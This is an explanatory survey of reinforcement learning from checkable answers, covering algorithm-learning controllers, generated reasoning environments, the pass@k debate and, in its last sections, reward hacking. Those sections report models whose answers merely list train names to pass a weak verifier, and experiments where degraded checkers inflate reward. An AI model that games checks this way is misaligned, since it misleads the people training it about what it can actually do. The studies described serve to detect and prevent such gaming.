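A program that checks answers can filter a model's training data, and it can also compute the reward for *reinforcement learning*. In reinforcement learning, a learner tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned a high one. When the reward comes from checking the answer, nobody has to write a trace or a worked solution, and the learner has to find the steps itself.

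### A controller that moves over a tape

Zaremba, Mikolov and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Simple Algorithms from Examples*, trained a small network, the controller, to process symbols one at a time. The input is on a tape or a two-dimensional grid, and the controller sees only the symbol under its read head. At each step it can move the head and can also write a symbol on an output tape. To add two numbers, it starts at the last digit of the upper number. It has to learn the sums of all pairs of digits, a route over the grid, and how to carry.

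The controller receives a reward of 1 for every correct symbol, and the attempt ends at the first wrong symbol. These rewards train only its actions, such as moving the head. It learns which symbol to write from the correct symbols, as in supervised learning.

For the actions, Zaremba and colleagues used Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. After each action, the estimate changes to

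(1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (R + γ max Q(s′, a′)).

Here R is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α determines how far the estimate moves, and the discount γ, which is at most 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

In this form the method failed on most of the tasks. One difficulty is that the right value of Q depends on the length of the problem. A perfect controller with 100 symbols left to write will receive a total reward of 100, and one with 5 left will receive 5, even if both should make the same move. Zaremba and colleagues therefore divided Q by the number of symbols left, so that a correct action has a value near 1 at any length. This requires a little extra supervision, since the learner must be given the number of symbols left. They also updated each estimate from the rewards of several successive actions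 instead of one, and added a penalty that pushes the values of wrong actions towards zero.

The table gives the share of ten training runs that succeeded. For 100 digits, success meant solving 50 test problems without a mistake:

| Task | Plain Q-learning, 100 digits | With all three changes, 100 digits | With all three changes, 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reversing | 0% | 90% | 90% |
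| Following arrows on a grid | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Adding two numbers | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Adding three numbers | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Multiplying by a single digit | 0% | 100% | 0% |

A curriculum lengthened the sequences until the controller could solve those of length 100, so the last column is the better test of length generalization. Adding three numbers also needed a curriculum that began with examples without carries.

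The table's results for reversing and following arrows come from a controller without a hidden state. To reverse a sequence, the head has to move right until it reaches an end marker, then move left while copying. Controllers with memory, trained on short sequences, learned to turn around after about as many steps as the training sequences had symbols. They reversed new sequences of the training length correctly but failed on longer ones. The same thing happened when Zaremba and colleagues supplied the correct movements, so reinforcement learning was not the cause. A controller without a hidden state can't count its steps, so it has to rely on the marker.

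Rewards can also reinforce lucky guesses. Learning to add took a median of 14.5 minutes in base 4 and 21 minutes in base 10, but 250 minutes in base 2. Base 2 has only two digits, so a controller that has moved to the wrong place will still often write the correct digit. Zaremba and colleagues concluded that a rare but reliable reward is better than a frequent but unreliable one.

### Generators and checkers

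Similar tasks soon became a standard test for reinforcement learning methods. *OpenAI Gym* (2016) describes a collection of environments that includes an "algorithmic" category, in which difficulty depends on sequence length. *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists six of these tasks, from copying a sequence to adding three numbers written in reverse. In *Improving Policy Gradient by Exploring Under-appreciated Rewards* (2016), an agent counts as successful on such a task if its average reward over 100 attempts reaches a set threshold.

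Researchers now use generated tasks to train language models. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program scores the answer. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 task generators with checkers, covering algebra, graphs, logic, games and other subjects. Like the CLRS benchmark, it can produce unlimited instances, but it supplies no hints.

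Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, built 400 such environments, each with a text template, a generator and a checker. For sorting, the template asks the model to put a list of numbers in ascending order. The generator draws a random list, whose length depends on the difficulty level, and the checker compares the model's answer with the output of a sorting program. The model is not allowed to run code, because Zeng and colleagues want it to practise the reasoning.

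Other checkers don't need to solve the problem. The Sudoku generator fills in a complete grid and hides some of the cells, and the checker accepts any answer that obeys the rules. For integration, the generator chooses a function and gives the model its derivative, and the model has to recover the function.

Difficulty matters because GRPO, a common training method, samples several answers to each problem and learns from the differences between their rewards. If every answer is right or every answer is wrong, there are no differences to learn from. With 16 independent attempts per problem, a model that succeeds half the time will almost always produce both right and wrong answers. At a success rate of 1%, only 15% of problems produce both, and at 99.9%, fewer than 2% do.

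Zeng and colleagues therefore adjust the difficulty separately in each environment. Training starts at level 0. Once the model has made a minimum number of attempts at the highest current level, the program adds a new level if the model's accuracy there is at least 90%. Problems come from a sliding window of levels. With a window of four, for example, a model that has reached level 10 receives problems from levels 7 to 10.

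They compared this schedule with fixed ranges of difficulty on sorting and multiplication. With only levels 0 and 1, the model mastered every problem and then stopped learning. With levels up to 100, most problems were too hard for it to learn from. The adaptive schedule did about as well as, or better than, a range of 0 to 20, which matched the test exactly. When models trained on 256 environments together, the highest level reached after 400 steps varied from 0 to 12 across environments, so no single range would have suited them all.

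### Gains on trained and untrained tasks

Stojanovski and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on one category of tasks at a time, then tested it on a task from the same category that they had left out of training. Accuracy rose by 11.7 percentage points in algebra, 7.4 in algorithmic tasks and 2.0 in cognition. In games it rose from zero to 3.3%, and they suggest that training created an entirely new ability. However, each evaluation used 50 problems and three runs, so 3.3% is about five correct answers out of 150.

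Training on one category also changed accuracy on others:

| Tested on | Before training | After algorithmic tasks | After games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8% | 52.9% | 45.6% |
| Geometry | 0.8% | 23.2% | 6.8% |
| Arithmetic | 29.6% | 45.2% | not tested |
| ARC (visual puzzles as text) | 6.5% | not tested | 4.3% |

Some of these gains may come from better formatting, because training also rewarded correct formatting and a checker may not recognize a badly formatted answer. Results on established mathematics tests were mixed. After training on generated mathematics tasks, the Qwen model rose from 48.5% to 58.2% on MATH, a collection of competition problems. A Llama model of similar size gained only 1.1 points on MATH, and both models gained 0.5 points on GSM8K. These three gains are too small to distinguish from sampling error.

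Zeng and colleagues started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 processor-hours of training on a fixed dataset. Training it for another 1,100 hours on their 400 environments raised its average score on six mathematics, coding and logic benchmarks by 3.37 points, compared with 0.49 points from another 3,600 hours on the old dataset.

Accuracy on 50 held-out environments rose as the number of training environments increased from 1 to 4, 16 and 256. A single environment can already generate unlimited problems, so the improvement came from the variety of tasks rather than from more data of the same kind.

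Later collections extend the range of tasks. Most such environments are in English, so *Multilingual Reasoning Gym* (2026) adds other languages. *TRON* (2026) has 520 environments with questions about generated images. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) combines existing environments. If a program can compute the right outputs of f and g, it can also check g(f(x)), so a list-sorting task and a task about sorted lists can become one longer problem. *Reasoning Core* (2026) instead uses generated tasks as a source of written solutions for supervised training.

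### New procedures or more reliable ones

A model that improves from 5% to 80% may have learned a new procedure, or it may now use more often one that it already had. To tell these apart, researchers use *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of solving it within k attempts is

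1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and after training it solves one 80% of the time and the other never. Its pass@1 rises from 5% to 40%, but its pass@128 falls from 99.9% to 50% because it can no longer solve the second problem.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning benchmarks. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce but narrows the range of problems they can solve. Training on answers from a stronger model did widen that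 range.

A model given many attempts can also reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25, so luck does not explain the result there.

These were not algorithmic tasks, and the base models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. For *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) wanted tasks that no model could have seen, so they invented a programming language. They based it on Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. In one family of problems, the program must accept every robot whose tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

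A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved none of these problems in 128 attempts at each. Training with a reward only for fully correct programs failed because no attempt earned the reward. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the model for the share of test cases its program passed. Progress soon stopped, with fewer than 1% of programs fully correct. This may be because a program that rejects every robot already passes all the tests in which rejection is right.

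From that point they rewarded only complete success again. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%, including on test problems with patterns not used in training, so the model had learned something general about this family. But zero successes in 128 attempts doesn't prove that the base model could never write such a program. If it made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test problems, the 12,800 failures would still be consistent with a success rate of about 1 in 4,000.

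The method failed on a harder Manufactoria family, where the model never produced a fully correct program even with partial credit. The choice of earlier tasks also mattered. Training first on recognizing patterns prepared the model for the pattern problems, but training first on comparing numbers, which was about as difficult, did not. Zaremba and colleagues had found that finer rewards can slow learning. When the reward was the probability the controller gave to the correct symbol, learning the reversal task took about 60 minutes instead of 3.

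Sun and colleagues tested transfer with programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training on simple versions, the model solved 50% to 75% of slightly harder ones but fewer than 10% of the hardest. It also solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two kinds of motion it had practised separately. It still solved almost none of the problems with a qualitatively different kind of motion, such as perfectly periodic paths.

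*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) also disputes that RLVR can only select among existing abilities. In one experiment, the base model produced the desired output about 0.5% of the time. Training failed when only complete success was rewarded, but detailed partial rewards raised the rate to nearly 50%. This shows how much the reward matters, but it is weak evidence of a new ability. At 0.5% per attempt, the base model would have a 47% chance of producing the output at least once in 128 attempts, and a more than 99% chance in 1,000.

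*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) tests models that act over several turns, for example in the grid game FrozenLake. With three training algorithms, the trained models continued to outperform their base models as the number of attempts grew. Yue and colleagues had suggested interaction over several turns as a possible way past the limit they found.

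Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks and rewards. A pass-or-fail reward can reinforce only answers that the model already produces, so training with it mostly improves reliability. Partial credit can lead a model to programs it had practically no chance of writing before, but it requires someone to supply test cases that show progress in the right direction.

### When the checker accepts wrong answers

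*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) calls an accepted wrong answer a *hack*. If the checker accepts every correct answer, then

share accepted = share correct + share hacked.

Training increases the reward, but the increase can come from more correct solutions or from more reward hacking. For example, a model that goes from solving 60% of tasks correctly and hacking the reward on 5% to solving 50% and hacking 40% earns more reward even though it solves fewer tasks correctly.

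Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, documented this in a generated logic task. The model receives descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and has to find a rule that separates the two groups. If train0 has a red car and heads east, and train1 has a blue car and heads west, one valid rule is "trains with a red car head east". But a checker that tests only whether the answer classifies the given trains correctly also accepts "train0 heads east".

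To catch such answers, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars and checked the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works, while a list of names fails. The table shows results on the 250 hardest tasks, with reasoning effort in brackets where they varied it:

| Model | Valid rules | Answers that only list names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini (high) | 44% | 59 |
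| GPT-5 mini (medium) | 23% | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini (low) | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 |

Some answers disguised the list as a rule, for example by saying that a train heads east if it has any of several cars, each identified by name. More reasoning led GPT-5 mini to give more of these answers, but also to find many more valid rules.

None of the models that Helff and colleagues classed as trained without RLVR gave such answers, though their classification of OpenAI's models is a presumption. Two OLMo models trained with RLVR also gave none. OLMo-3.1, which had the same training for longer, gave 13 across all 1,000 tasks.

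A training experiment gives better evidence of the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one with the faulty checker and one with the checker that renames the objects. For the copy trained with the faulty checker, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The faulty checker's score then kept rising while the other levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. No gap appeared for the copy trained with the stricter checker.

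*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which a model with 4 billion parameters trained on rewards from a degraded checker while an exact checker scored every answer. One degraded checker lowered the true score in every repeated run, compared with training on the exact reward. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) found that realistic bugs in checkers for mathematics, code and calls to software tools can lead to high rewards for wrong answers. It recommends testing a checker on many unusual inputs before training to find out what it wrongly accepts. Zeng and colleagues wrote all 400 of their environments by hand, partly because language models had trouble writing checkers that could handle varied answers.

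### Goals without a checker

Zeng and colleagues think that rewards from programs that check answers could eventually train models on problems that people can't easily solve, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. But such a program still has to define success. Nobody can write a program that defines a good transit system, for example, and they leave tasks such as creative writing to future work.

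Iterated amplification is meant for goals that have no checker, so Christiano and colleagues did not use the ground truth to set X's training answers or the curriculum. In Zeng and colleagues' environments, the checker determines both the reward and the difficulty. Their results, like those of expert iteration in board games, therefore provide little evidence about learning without a checker.

The renaming test suggests an intermediate option. To use it, Helff and colleagues didn't need to know the right rule, only that the trains' names should make no difference. People could make similar checks on answers they can't judge as a whole. If renaming the stations changes which of two transit plans a model prefers, its judgement is unreliable, but if its preference stays the same, it could still be choosing the worse plan.
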